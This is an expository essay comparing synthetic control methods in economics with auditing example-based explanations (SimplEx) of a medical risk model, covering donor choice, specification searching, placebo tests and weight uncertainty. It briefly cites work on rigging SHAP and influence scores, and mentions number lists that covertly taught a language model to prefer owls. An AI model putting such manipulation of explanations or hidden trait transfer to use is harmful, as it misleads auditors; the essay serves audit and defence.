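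They keep Austria in the donor pool and correct for the effect on it. Let θ be the effect of reunification on West Germany in some year, and γ its effect on Austria. Because Austria makes up 42% of synthetic West Germany, 42% of γ ends up there too. Di Stefano and Mellace also build a synthetic Austria, in which West Germany has 33% of the weight. If both fits are otherwise accurate, the two ordinary estimates are

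$$\hat\theta = \theta - 0.42\,\gamma, \qquad \hat\gamma = \gamma - 0.33\,\theta .$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\theta = \frac{\hat\theta + 0.42\,\hat\gamma}{1 - 0.42 \times 0.33}.$$

Suppose reunification really cost West Germany 2,000 dollars per head and Austria 500. The ordinary estimate for West Germany would be a loss of 1,790 dollars. The estimate for Austria would be a gain of 160 dollars, because synthetic Austria contains a third of West Germany's much larger loss. The formula recovers West Germany's true loss of 2,000 dollars from these two estimates.

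The correction also enlarges errors in the two fits, here by about 16%, because the formula divides by 0.86. If each country had 90% of the weight in the other's synthetic version, errors would grow more than fivefold. A simpler correction builds synthetic Austria without West Germany, which avoids the division but may fit Austria less well.

Both versions require the researcher to say in advance which donors the event may have affected. If reunification also affected the United States, which has 22% of the weight, that effect would stay in the estimate unless the researcher had listed that country.

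Di Stefano and Mellace recommend reporting the ordinary estimate, the estimate without Austria, and both corrected versions. Leaving Austria out gives an average loss about 1.4 times as large as their full correction does. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how one donor is handled, though both methods find a loss.

### Which cases should stay out of a corpus?

The economists' rules do not carry over directly, because no event separates Joe from the patients in the corpus. But each rule removes comparisons that look more informative than they are, and a corpus can contain such comparisons too. The counterparts below are inferences from Abadie's reasons for the rules, and neither he nor Crabbé and colleagues propose them.

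A near-duplicate of the target poses the same problem as a donor that went through the same event. If the corpus contained a second record of Joe, from a visit a month earlier, SimplEx would give it nearly all the weight and leave almost no residual. The doctor would learn only that Joe's two records are similar. If a clerical code drove the prediction, both records would probably contain it, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

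Spillovers correspond to recorded outcomes that the model helped to produce. For example, a hospital might fill gaps in its records with the model's predictions. If the model is wrong about 10% of patients and supplied half of the recorded outcomes, a doctor who compares its predictions with the records will find errors for only about 5%.

Predictions can also affect outcomes by changing treatment. If doctors treated patients less aggressively when the model predicted death, some predictions would help cause the deaths that seemed to confirm them. An auditor could restrict the corpus to patients whose outcomes occurred before the hospital adopted the model. But those patients received older treatments, so the auditor would face the same kind of trade-off that economists face with Austria.

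A past case with a wrongly recorded outcome is like a comparison country with a shock of its own. SimplEx ignores recorded outcomes when it sets the weights, so the error does not affect the reconstructed score. But if Bill's record says he died when he actually survived, a doctor who reads it will be misled about the case that carries two thirds of the weight.

Removing such records can introduce a different bias. Suppose 3% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the model is wrong about 15% of patients, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. When the model and the record disagree, the model is then wrong about 85% of the time. Deleting the records that disagree with the model would therefore mostly delete evidence of its mistakes. Checking outcomes against an independent source, such as death certificates, would be safer.

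The counterpart of a donor that is too different is a patient from another population, and here there is a worked example.

### Two doctors and one patient

Crabbé and colleagues imagine an American and a British doctor using a risk model trained on American patients with prostate cancer. The British patients in the study's data are generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. The American doctor chooses a corpus of 1,000 American patients, and the British doctor 1,000 British ones. Each doctor knows the model's prediction and the real outcome for everyone in their corpus, and wants to use SimplEx to anticipate wrong predictions.

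Both doctors then explain the same incorrect prediction for a British patient. The American doctor's list has patients with very similar features, and the model was right about all of them, so the prediction looks sound. On the British doctor's list, the model was wrong about the most relevant patient, which gives the doctor a reason to distrust the prediction.

The model was also wrong about a second British patient. For this patient, the lists from both corpora consist mostly of patients the model was wrong about, so both doctors would be suspicious.

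Both explanations of the first patient can be accurate descriptions of the model, which places this patient near certain Americans and near certain Britons. They lead to different conclusions because the two groups had different outcomes. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that similar patients from different places can fare differently, and that only the British corpus "really matters" for a British patient.

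A rule that only required similar records would not have prevented the mistake, because the American patients had very similar features. The difference presumably lies in something the records do not contain, such as how the two countries diagnose or treat the disease.

These two patients were picked from those the model was wrong about, so they do not show how often a British corpus would raise a false alarm. Suppose the model is wrong about 150 of 1,000 patients. Suppose also that 60% of those 150 patients, and 20% of the other 850, have a most relevant case that the model was wrong about. A doctor who treats such a case as a warning would get 90 justified warnings and 170 false alarms.

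Crabbé and colleagues see the free choice of corpus as a benefit. Users cannot always obtain a model's training data, and a doctor may understand a prediction better through patients they know. The example partly supports this view, because a method limited to the training data would have shown the British doctor only American patients.

But the American doctor also chose patients freely, used familiar ones, and was falsely reassured. Patients the reader knows are not always the right comparison for the target.

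Who chooses the corpus also matters. Swapping one corpus for another gives a doctor a useful way to question the model, but a company that wants to sell the model has a reason to choose the corpus that makes it look reliable. Crabbé and colleagues don't offer a rigorous method for selecting the best corpus and leave that to future work.

### Trying several versions

An analyst who tries many versions of a method and reports only the most convenient result can mislead readers, even if every version is defensible. Economists call this specification searching. Synthetic control should offer some protection, because researchers can calculate the weights without the outcomes after the event. But they still have to decide what the weights should match.

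Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much room researchers have to pick a favourable result. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets, each with 20 units and no true effect, and analysed each one with seven common versions of synthetic control. The versions differed only in which earlier outcomes the weights had to match. Some matched all of them or a large share, one matched only their average, and one matched only the first, middle and last.

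A result counted as significant if the treated unit stood out more than any of the other 19 did under the same procedure. For any single version, this happens by chance 5% of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one version is significant.

| Periods before the event | All seven versions | Five versions that match many earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| 32 | 14.6% | 10.0% |
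| 100 | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| 400 | 13.4% | 7.7% |

Searching through all seven versions nearly triples the rate of false positives. Seven independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 30% of the time, so the versions overlap considerably. A longer history barely helps, because two of the versions match only an average or three values however much data there is. Without those two, the rate falls slowly towards 5% as the history gets longer. Keeping only the versions that fit well before the event does not solve the problem.

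Ferman and colleagues also reanalysed German reunification in fourteen ways, using each of the seven specifications with and without characteristics such as schooling and trade. West Germany stood out more than all sixteen donors in nine of them. It came second in three, sixth in one and tenth in one. Only first place counts as significant at the 10% level, so a researcher could have reported either a significant or a non-significant effect.

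However, the original finding is better supported than this count suggests. The sixth and tenth places came from the versions that match only three values or only the average, without other characteristics. West Germany ranks first in the version that Ferman and colleagues recommend by default, which matches all earlier outcomes.

Ferman and colleagues stress in their 2018 working paper that their results do not show that researchers have searched this way. They also cite evidence that the estimates can change with the software or even the order of the data.

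Their simulations vary what the weights must match but keep the donors the same. Someone who explains a model can vary the corpus as well as the hidden layer and the number of cases. This probably leaves even more room for searching, and simple arithmetic supports this inference. Suppose a hospital draws corpora at random from a very large set of records, and nine corpora in ten produce a list for Joe that includes at least one patient the model was wrong about. After twenty draws, the hospital has an 88% chance of finding a list with no such patient. Each corpus would be a genuine random sample, and the residual could be small every time.

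### Deliberate manipulation

SHAP, a widely used method, scores a model's features by comparing cases with a reference sample. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that someone could choose this sample dishonestly to shrink a sensitive feature's score by up to 90%, without changing the model or being detected. An auditor who repeats the calculation on the same sample will get the same misleading score, so reproducing the score does not show that the sample was fair.

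Laberge and colleagues did not test SimplEx, which uses its corpus differently, so applying their warning to it is an inference. Misleading someone with SimplEx might take less skill, since leaving the patients the model was wrong about out of the corpus would already make the explanation quite misleading.

Switching to influence scores does not remove the danger. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) found in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that an adversary can systematically distort these scores for logistic regression models, which are much simpler than large neural networks.

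*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers schemes that pay people according to how much their data contributes to a model. In tests with images and text, the paper's attacks raised the payments by at least 185%. An auditor who uses influence scores therefore also needs to know who controlled the data and what they stood to gain.

### Leaving out one case at a time

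A common check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out a different donor that received weight each time. For West Germany this gives five new estimates. Abadie reports that all of them follow GDP closely before 1990 and show a loss afterwards, although Di Stefano and Mellace found a much larger error without Austria. If leaving out a donor changes the result a lot but barely affects the fit, Abadie suggests checking whether that donor had a shock or an intervention of its own.

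Ferguson and Ross tested this check on donors, for which the right answer is known because the event did not affect them. They built a synthetic version of each donor from the others, then recalculated it without each contributing unit in turn. In the last year of data, the real outcome fell outside the range of these estimates for 29 of 38 states in the California study, 11 of 16 countries in the German study, and 21 of 34 units in a study of the Mariel boatlift.

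Leaving out donors one at a time can show that no single donor drives the result, but it does not show how large the error may be. As Ferguson and Ross point out, this check tests for only one kind of mistake, giving weight to a single unit that should not have been in the pool. It will not reveal a problem that all the donors share.

An auditor could apply the same check to a corpus by removing a case and refitting the weights, without retraining the model, though this is again an inference. In the earlier example of four patients around one target, suppose the explanation gives Rosa and Karl half the weight each. Without Rosa, the only exact fit gives Nina and Omar half each. The score stays the same, but the weighted share of patients who died rises from 50% to 100%.

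An auditor who looked only at the score would call this explanation stable. The check is useful only if the auditor also compares which patients are listed and, when a doctor will rely on the list, those patients' outcomes.

### Disclosing the candidates

Removing cases from the corpus cannot show how the result would have changed if other cases had been included. Ferguson and Ross therefore want researchers to disclose all the units they could have used and exactly how they chose among them.

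For a corpus, the disclosure could include the number of candidates, the reasons for leaving some out, and how often the model was right about the candidates and about the corpus. If it was right about 85% of the candidates but 99% of the corpus, a reader would know to ask why. Hospitals cannot publish patients' records, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence. Better still, the auditor could draw the corpus from the full set of candidates, so that the company being audited did not control the sample. These proposals are inferences from the work on donor pools and on SHAP.

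Automatic selection can replace some of the judgement. Greathouse and colleagues compare two procedures that use only outcomes from before the event. Forward selection starts with an empty pool and repeatedly adds the donor that most improves the prediction of the treated unit's past, until further donors no longer help enough. The other procedure summarises the shape of each unit's history in a few numbers, groups units with similar histories, and keeps the group that contains the treated unit.

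Such methods are especially useful when analysts can't judge the candidates themselves. In a study of hotel prices in Barcelona, the booking company had hidden the names of the 82 other cities in the data, which contained no information about them except prices.

However, forward selection never removes a donor it has added, and can overfit. Neither procedure would detect a spillover, since a neighbour's similar past makes it more likely to enter the pool. Both are also hard to apply to patients, who have no series of past outcomes to compare when the outcome is death. The simplest automatic rule for a corpus may be to draw a random sample from a clearly defined population, such as all British patients diagnosed in certain years.

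When several choices are reasonable, Ferman and colleagues recommend reporting many versions, always including the one that matches all earlier outcomes. Readers then need a rule for combining them. Accepting an effect whenever any one version shows it brings back the false positives, while requiring every version to show it can be too strict. A hospital could show a doctor both the American and the British lists and explain beforehand which one matters for which patients.

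### Fixing the corpus before the decision

Abadie notes that economists can publish their weights before the later outcomes exist, or even before the event happens, so that they cannot adjust the donor pool to get the result they want. But Ferman and colleagues point out that researchers often have the later outcomes before they could register a study. Publishing the weights at that point is weak evidence that they didn't adjust the donor pool.

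Fixing the choices in advance should be easier for explanations, because a model in use keeps making new decisions. None of the works discussed here tests this inference. Before explaining its first prediction, a hospital could give an outside auditor a copy of the corpus and a record of its chosen hidden layer, distance measure and maximum number of cases. If the hospital later changed the corpus to make Joe's prediction look better, the auditor could tell.

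A company could still choose a fixed corpus that makes the model look good in general, so the auditor would still need to see the candidates it chose from. The corpus would also go out of date as treatments improve. The hospital could commit at the start to a rule for updating it, such as drawing a new random sample every January from patients whose outcomes are known by then.

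## Which placebo tests can an auditor borrow?

Fixing the corpus in advance stops a hospital from tailoring Joe's explanation, but the explanation could still be poor. Economists often check a result with a placebo test, in which they apply the same procedure where no effect should exist and see how large an effect they estimate. The tests on 13 Spanish regions without terrorism were placebo tests. An auditor can run similar tests on explanations but has to interpret the results differently.

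### Pretending that other countries reunified

West Germany fell behind its synthetic version after 1990. A gap could have opened without reunification too, because no average of other countries tracks a country perfectly. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller therefore measure the gaps for countries that did not reunify. The test, as Abadie describes it, works as follows:

1. Pick a donor, such as France, and pretend that it reunified in 1990.
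2. Build a synthetic France from all the other countries in the data.
3. Compute the typical gap between France and synthetic France before 1990, and the typical gap after 1990.
4. Divide the gap after 1990 by the gap before 1990.
5. Do the same for West Germany and every other donor, and rank the ratios.

In symbols, the typical gap for country *j* over a period of *T* years, and the ratio, are

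$$R_j = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(Y_{jt}-\hat Y^{N}_{jt}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad r_j = \frac{R_j(\text{after})}{R_j(\text{before})}.$$

Dividing the later gap by the earlier one matters because some countries never had a good synthetic version. Switzerland was richer than the others for most of the years before 1990, so no average of them could match it. If a country like that has a typical gap of 2,000 dollars before 1990 and 2,400 after, its ratio is only 1.2, even though its later gap is large. A country whose gap grows from 100 dollars to 1,500 has a ratio of 15.

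The p-value is the share of all *J* + 1 countries whose ratio is at least as large as the treated country's:

$$p = \frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\mathbb{1}[\,r_j \ge r_1\,].$$

The *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method supplementary appendix* (2025) shows that West Germany has the highest ratio of the seventeen countries, so its p-value is 1/17, or 0.059. The calculation always counts the treated country itself, so with sixteen donors the p-value cannot be lower, however large the effect. Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that a test at the usual 5% level can never find an effect in the German or the Basque data.

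A proposed placebo test leaves out two units at a time instead of one. With *N* units, this raises the number of comparisons from roughly *N* to roughly *N*², which makes the p-values much finer. In simulations with 30 American states, the ordinary test could never reach significance at the 2% level. The leave-two-out test could, and it still produced false positives less than 2% of the time. For California's tobacco programme, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.026 and the leave-two-out test gives 0.024.

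West Germany's first place depends on how GDP is measured. *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"* (Francis, 2025) reports that the original study used GDP in current dollars but described it as GDP in 2002 dollars. The 2025 appendix labels the figures as current dollars. With the series that the study described, the p-value stays below 0.10, but other checks give weaker results. Real GDP figures also depend on the reference year. Francis tried every year from 1960 to 2003, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10, which with sixteen donors means that West Germany came first.

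Francis also objects that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. Such a country can matter even with no weight in synthetic West Germany, because it would also serve as a placebo. A country that had a banking crisis in 1991 could easily have a higher ratio than West Germany, which would move West Germany into second place and double the p-value.

### Moving the event to an earlier date

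Economists can also keep the country and change the date, which they call backdating. Abadie fits the weights as if German reunification had happened in 1980. The true effect over the next ten years should be zero, because Germany had not yet reunified, and synthetic West Germany stays close to the real country throughout that period. A gap opens around 1990, as in the original analysis, but it is somewhat smaller. The appendix includes a similar test for 1975.

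A gap opening in 1983 would have suggested that the method predicts West Germany badly. It could also have meant that people were already reacting to the prospect of reunification, but hardly anyone expected that in 1983. A gap in a backdated test is therefore evidence against the method, unlike a high rank for West Germany in the test across countries, which is evidence of an effect.

Backdating moves the treatment to an earlier date in the same country, so it doesn't require supposing that a country such as France reunified. But a few dates in one country give only a small placebo distribution. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) pools placebo places with placebo dates when there are few donors. For example, adding ten earlier dates to sixteen donors would lower the smallest possible p-value from 1/17 to 1/27, or 0.037. This looks more precise than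 it is, because tests that begin in 1978 and 1979 share most of their data and are likely to succeed or fail together.

Such checks can also be less stable than the main estimate. *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* (2018) found that switching software or reordering the variables barely changed the results of the main German analysis but substantially changed those of several robustness checks.

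### Tests that researchers already run on explanations

Researchers have also tested explanations with placebos, though not by ranking a target among placebo targets. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others proposed comparing a trained model's explanations with those of a model with random parameters. They designed the test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model. The random model has learned nothing, so if both models' explanations look the same, those explanations can't be showing what the trained model learned.

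*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to methods that explain a decision by similar training cases. For each of 500 test cases, the paper ranked the training cases by similarity, once with a trained model and once with a random one, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near zero means that the ranking depends on the model, and a correlation of one means that the model makes no difference to the ranking.

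Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user. In the same-class test, the most similar training case must belong to the class that the model predicted, because it would be odd to justify calling a picture a cat by its resemblance to a dog. For the harder same-subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell only these two apart. The most similar case then had to come from the same original class as the target, so a frog would fail as an explanation for a cat even if the model had learned to put both in the same large class.

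They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives average success rates for some of the fourteen similarity measures they compared.

| Measure of similarity | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
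| Inner product in the last hidden layer | Not always | 58% | 28% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | over 99% | 75% |

Distance in the last hidden layer, which SimplEx uses, passed the test with random models, though SimplEx itself was not among the methods tested. The inner product in the same layer, which ridge weights and representer points use, failed it. On two of the datasets, its rankings for the trained and random models correlated above 0.7.

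Hanawa and colleagues recommend the angle between gradients, but its near-perfect score in the same-class test is weaker evidence than it appears. They show for a simple linear classifier that the measure contains a factor that can be negative only for cases from different classes, so which cases count as similar depends partly on the training cases' labels. The measure's 75% in the subclass test is better evidence, because this factor did no better than chance there.

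Influence functions did badly because a few training cases have very large gradients, and these ranked highest for almost any target. This makes influence functions poor at explaining a decision by similar cases, but they may still predict the results of retraining, which is their purpose. The lists of numbers that taught a language model to prefer owls would also fail a same-class test, even though they caused the preference.

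The distance between raw inputs ignores the model, yet it did as well in the subclass test as distance in the last hidden layer. So a method can choose sensible-looking cases without revealing anything about the model. A method can also pass the test with random models while choosing cases arbitrarily. For example, a program that used the model's parameters only to seed a random draw of patients would pass, because a different model would give a different draw. Hanawa and colleagues therefore call all three tests minimal requirements.

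Judging from how SimplEx works, a close fit would not distinguish a trained model from a random one. Even a random network ends in a linear step, so any mix of past patients that reproduces a patient's latent representation also reproduces the network's score, although that score is meaningless. An auditor who runs SimplEx on a random network should therefore compare the list of patients it returns with the list for the trained model, rather than comparing the residuals.

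### A placebo test for one explanation

None of these tests shows whether the explanation of one particular decision is sound. The proposed test below adapts the economists' methods to check this. Neither Abadie nor Crabbé and colleagues suggest it, and it has no results yet.

Economists fit weights to the years before an event and then look at other years. With SimplEx, a good fit already guarantees a close match to the score, so the auditor needs to check quantities that the fit doesn't guarantee. For example, the auditor can alter the same feature in the records of Joe and every patient on his list, rerun the model, and see how the scores change. If the model treats Joe like a mix of 66% Bill and 34% Max, his score should change by about 66% of Bill's change plus 34% of Max's. This prediction can easily fail because the altered records go through the nonlinear part of the network again.

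Here is a made-up example with four alterations. The numbers are changes in the raw score, death minus survival.

| Alteration | Joe | Bill | Max | 66% Bill, 34% Max | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years older | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Tumour one stage lower | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Blood marker halved | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clerical code removed | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

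The mix predicts Joe's response to the medical changes fairly well, but not his response to the loss of the clerical code. Joe's score was high partly because of the code, and Bill's was high for medical reasons. But their latent representations were similar, so this difference did not show up in the residual.

Let $s(x)$ be the score for a record *x*, and let $D_k(x)$ be its change under alteration *k*. With *K* alterations, the test error and the ratio are

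$$E = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(D_k(x)-\sum_c w^c D_k(x^c)\Big)^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad r = \frac{E}{\text{residual}}.$$

The test error here is about 1.0. If Joe's residual is 0.2, the ratio is 5. This ratio divides a score by a distance in latent space, so 5 has no meaning by itself. An auditor can still rank it against other patients' ratios, which have the same units.

To get those ratios, the auditor draws placebo targets from the corpus. Each one leaves the corpus while SimplEx explains it using the remaining patients, and the auditor then applies the same four alterations. Suppose there are 99 placebo targets, and three of them have a ratio of at least 5. Counting Joe, four of 100 patients have a ratio that large, so

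$$p = \frac{1+3}{99+1} = 0.04.$$

With 99 placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. An auditor with a large corpus could use 999 and reach 0.001, since the test requires no retraining and there are more patients than countries to use as placebos.

The auditor should choose the alterations before seeing the results, for the same reason that economists should fix their specifications in advance. The altered records should also be plausible. If the model's training data included no patient with a very early tumour that had already spread, its response to such a record may be erratic, and we would learn little about Joe from the error. Some alterations affect only certain patients, as removing the code did. These can help find a hidden difference, but an alteration that changes none of the records makes the error look smaller than it is.

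### Reading the result in reverse

In the test across countries, a large ratio suggests that the event had an effect. The economist assumes that synthetic West Germany would have kept tracking the real country, and so attributes the gap to reunification. The auditor, however, made the same change to Joe's, Bill's and Max's records, so a large ratio suggests that the explanation fails, much as a gap in a backdated test suggests that the synthetic control fails. A p-value of 0.04, which would support an economist's claim of an effect, would therefore count against a hospital's explanation.

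SimplEx reproduces Joe's latent representation, as intended. But the failed test contradicts an assumption that readers might naturally draw from the weights, that the model would respond to changes in Joe's record as it does to changes in Bill's and Max's. An auditor who only wants to know where the model places Joe can ignore this result, but one who wants to know what would have changed the decision should not rely on Bill and Max.

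A small ratio is weak support because the alterations may have missed the feature that matters. If the table had left out the clerical code, Joe's test error would have been only about 0.1. The test could also reveal a problem with the model even when the explanation passes. If Bill and Max had the code too, and removing it lowered all three scores by 2, the error would be zero. The explanation would be sound in this respect, but the auditor would have learned that the model depends on a clerical code.

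The p-value is also weak because it compares Joe only with other patients. If SimplEx predicted everyone's responses badly, Joe could still rank in the middle and pass. And if the auditor ranked all 100 patients against one another, exactly four would land in the top 4%, however good or bad the explanations were. The auditor should also report the error in absolute terms, for example as an $R^2$ for the changes in score across all the patients tested. An $R^2$ near zero would mean that the weights do not help predict how the model responds to changes, whatever Joe's rank.

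### Were the placebos chosen like the target?

The p-value has an exact meaning only if treatment was assigned at random, with each unit equally likely to receive it. If the treatment had no effect, the treated unit then ranks in the top 4% no more than 4% of the time. Lei and Sudijono note that natural disasters can come close to random assignment. Political events rarely do. Abadie asks of the German case, "France would reunify with whom?", and treats equal chances as a benchmark rather than a description of how reunification came about.

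Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, measure how much a result depends on this benchmark. They give each unit a probability proportional to $e^{\varphi v_j}$, where $v_j$ is 0 or 1. With φ = 0, all units have the same probability. To challenge a significant result, they set $v_j$ to 1 for the treated unit and every unit that ranks above it, then raise φ until the result is no longer significant.

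For the Basque Country, Firpo and Possebom used a one-sided test, which counts only losses, and a different statistic that ignores the fit before terrorism. Three of the seventeen regions, including the Basque Country itself, had a result at least as extreme as the Basque Country's, for a p-value of 0.18. After they dropped three regions whose synthetic versions had fitted badly, two of the remaining fourteen did, for a p-value of 0.14. They consider it reasonable to reject the hypothesis of no effect on this basis in such a small sample, though neither p-value is significant at the 10% level.

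They then let the two most extreme regions be more likely to be the treated one. At φ = 0.495, each is 1.64 times as likely as any other region, and the p-value rises to

$$\frac{2 \times 1.64}{2 \times 1.64 + 12} \approx 0.21,$$

or three in fourteen. In simulated data of the same size, significant results survived on average until φ reached about 1, which makes the extreme regions 2.7 times as likely. Firpo and Possebom conclude that the Basque result is not very robust. Lei and Sudijono apply a similar analysis to California, whose result could lose significance at the 5% level once the states' chances differ from equality by a factor of about 1.4.

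Joe's p-value is 0.04 because four patients in 100 have a ratio as large as his. By the same formula, it would be 0.05 if each of those four was 1.26 times as likely as the others to become the subject of an audit. A difference that large could easily arise, since people are more likely to complain about decisions that look odd, and those may be the ones that mixes of other patients explain badly.

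An auditor can draw Joe at random from the same patients as the placebos, whereas economists cannot randomly choose which country reunifies. With a random draw, the p-value is exact, provided that SimplEx treats Joe and the placebos alike. For full symmetry, Joe should be available as a corpus case when SimplEx explains a placebo, just as West Germany can be used to build synthetic France.

If West Germany has weight in a donor's synthetic version, a loss in West Germany lowers that version and makes the donor appear to gain. Abadie notes that such placebo effects tend to have the opposite sign to the real one, so a test that counts only losses can detect a real loss more easily. The effect would be slight for Joe because he is one patient among a thousand.

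Random selection would not help if the placebos came from the model's training data and Joe did not. A network may represent patients it was trained on differently from new ones, so Joe could rank high only because he is new. The auditor should draw both Joe and the placebos from patients outside the training data. These precautions are inferences from the logic of the economists' test.

### Placebos that fit badly

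A placebo is a poor comparison if its synthetic version never fit it well. In the California study, New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person in every year before 1988, so no average of other states could match it. Utah had the lowest, and when McClelland and Gault repeated the analysis, the software could not produce a synthetic Utah.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller dropped states whose average squared error before the programme was more than twenty times California's, which removed five states. They also tried stricter limits of five times and twice California's error. The alternative is to divide each state's error after the programme by its error before it. Firpo and Possebom compared the two methods in simulations with 20 regions, testing at the 10% level. The table shows how often the test found an effect when there was none and when there was a moderate one.

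| Statistic | Placebos | No effect | Moderate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap after the event | All | 10% | 43% |
| Average gap after the event | Well-fitted only | 13% | 59% |
| Ratio of later to earlier error | All | 10% | 53% |
| Ratio of later to earlier error | Well-fitted only | 6% | 47% |

Dropping badly fitted placebos makes a test based on the plain gap better at detecting effects, but it also produces more false positives. It makes a test based on the ratio worse at detecting effects, because the ratio already accounts for fit and having fewer placebos makes significance harder to reach. An analyst who uses the ratio should therefore keep all the placebos.

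McClelland and Gault report an objection to the ratio from Ferman and Pinto, that researchers go ahead with a synthetic control only if it fits the treated unit closely but do not require this of the placebos. This selection makes the treated unit's earlier error small, which can inflate its ratio. McClelland and Gault still find the comparison useful, but advise treating a high rank as suggestive evidence, not a formal rejection of chance.

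In an audit, this would produce false alarms. Suppose a hospital shows doctors only explanations with a residual below 0.3. Joe's explanation has passed that filter, but the filter was not applied to the placebos, so his ratio may be high only because his residual is low. The obvious correction is to apply the same filter to the placebos.

A synthetic control hardly ever matches thirty years of GDP exactly, but SimplEx can match a latent representation exactly when the target lies inside the convex hull. The residual is then zero, so the ratio of test error to residual is infinite even if the test error is tiny. A residual of 0.001 causes nearly the same problem. An auditor with a large corpus should instead rank Joe's test error against those of placebos with similar residuals.

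Placebo runs can also help explain a failure. Ferguson and Ross built synthetic versions of Virginia and Delaware, neither of which had California's programme. Both fitted the years before 1989 well but predicted cigarette sales in 2000 badly. For Virginia, another mix of states fitted the earlier years almost as well and matched sales in 2000 exactly, so the earlier data were not enough to tell a good mix from a bad one. For Delaware, every mix that matched sales in 2000 fitted the earlier years unacceptably badly.

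An auditor could look for the same difference when Joe's explanation fails, though this too is an inference. If another mix has nearly the same residual and predicts his responses well, SimplEx has picked the wrong one of several close fits, and the hospital could show the doctor the better one. The auditor would have to test that mix on further alterations, because it was chosen to pass the old ones. If there is no such mix, the corpus has no good comparison for Joe, and adding patients who have the clerical code may help.

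### Random corpora as placebos

Placebo targets show whether Joe's explanation is unusually bad, but not whether SimplEx picked better patients than chance would. To test that, an auditor can keep Joe as the target and replace those patients.

The simplest version gives the weights of 66% and 34% to randomly drawn pairs and computes the test error for each pair. Suppose that 9 of 199 random pairs predict Joe's responses at least as well as Bill and Max do. Then p = (1 + 9)/(199 + 1) = 0.05. A small p supports the explanation here, because it means few random pairs match Bill and Max. If the alterations included the clerical code, Bill and Max would probably do much worse relative to the random pairs, because any pair that includes a patient with the code predicts at least part of the drop in Joe's score.

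Random pairs are easy to beat. A stricter test draws the pairs only from patients whose scores are close to Joe's, because any two high-risk patients might respond alike. If Bill and Max do no better than these pairs, naming them adds nothing to the score for this purpose.

Existing work only comes close to this idea. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses Hanawa and colleagues' class tests and gives the pass rate expected from scoring training cases at random, which is one in *C* for *C* classes of equal size. With ten equally common kinds of image, a random choice passes 10% of the time. The equal-size condition matters for medical data. In the full American records, 93.8% of the patients had survived or died of something else, so for a patient whom the model expects to survive, a random choice from those records would pass about 94% of the time, and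 a pass rate of 95% would be barely better than chance.

Random corpora can also help detect a hospital that has chosen its corpus selectively. The auditor draws 99 corpora of the same size from the full set of candidates, runs SimplEx on each, and counts how many of the listed patients the model was wrong about. In the earlier example, one random corpus in ten produced a list for Joe with no such patient. If the hospital's list has none either, about ten of the 99 random corpora will match it, so p is about 0.11, which is no reason for suspicion.

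The test becomes more powerful if the auditor uses the same corpora to explain many decisions. Suppose the explanations for 50 targets list 12 wrongly predicted patients when drawn from the hospital's corpus, and more than 30 when drawn from each of the 99 random corpora. The p-value is then 0.01. The hospital could have an innocent reason, such as leaving out patients with incomplete records, whose outcomes the model may predict less accurately. But it would have to give that reason, and the auditor could check it by leaving the same kind of patients out of the random corpora.

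## How uncertain are the weights and what they predict?

Despite its precise-looking weights, an explanation that gives Bill 66% and Max 34% leaves a doctor with three kinds of uncertainty when predicting what will happen to Joe. Patients with similar records can have different outcomes by chance. The weights can be wrong. And if the hospital retrained its network on the same data, it would get a somewhat different model, which might match Joe with different patients.

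### Noise in the cases' outcomes

Suppose each past case's outcome is the value we would expect from its characteristics plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. If we treat the weights as fixed, multiplying an error by $w_j$ multiplies its variance by $w_j^2$. The variances of independent errors add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j w_j Y_j\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2 .$$

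The sum of squared weights is 1 if a single case has all the weight and 1/*m* if *m* cases share it equally. One divided by this sum is therefore the effective number of cases. For West Germany the sum is

$$0.42^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.27,$$

so the average behaves like about 3.7 equally weighted countries, although five have weight. Its noise has a standard deviation of √0.27, or 52% of a single country's. Joe's two patients count as 1.8, and the noise in their average is 74% of a single patient's.

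Countries' errors are probably not independent, because many shocks hit several countries at once. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the noise in synthetic West Germany would be 80% of a single country's, instead of the 52% it would be if they were independent. Shocks that also hit the real West Germany add less error to the comparison, since they largely cancel.

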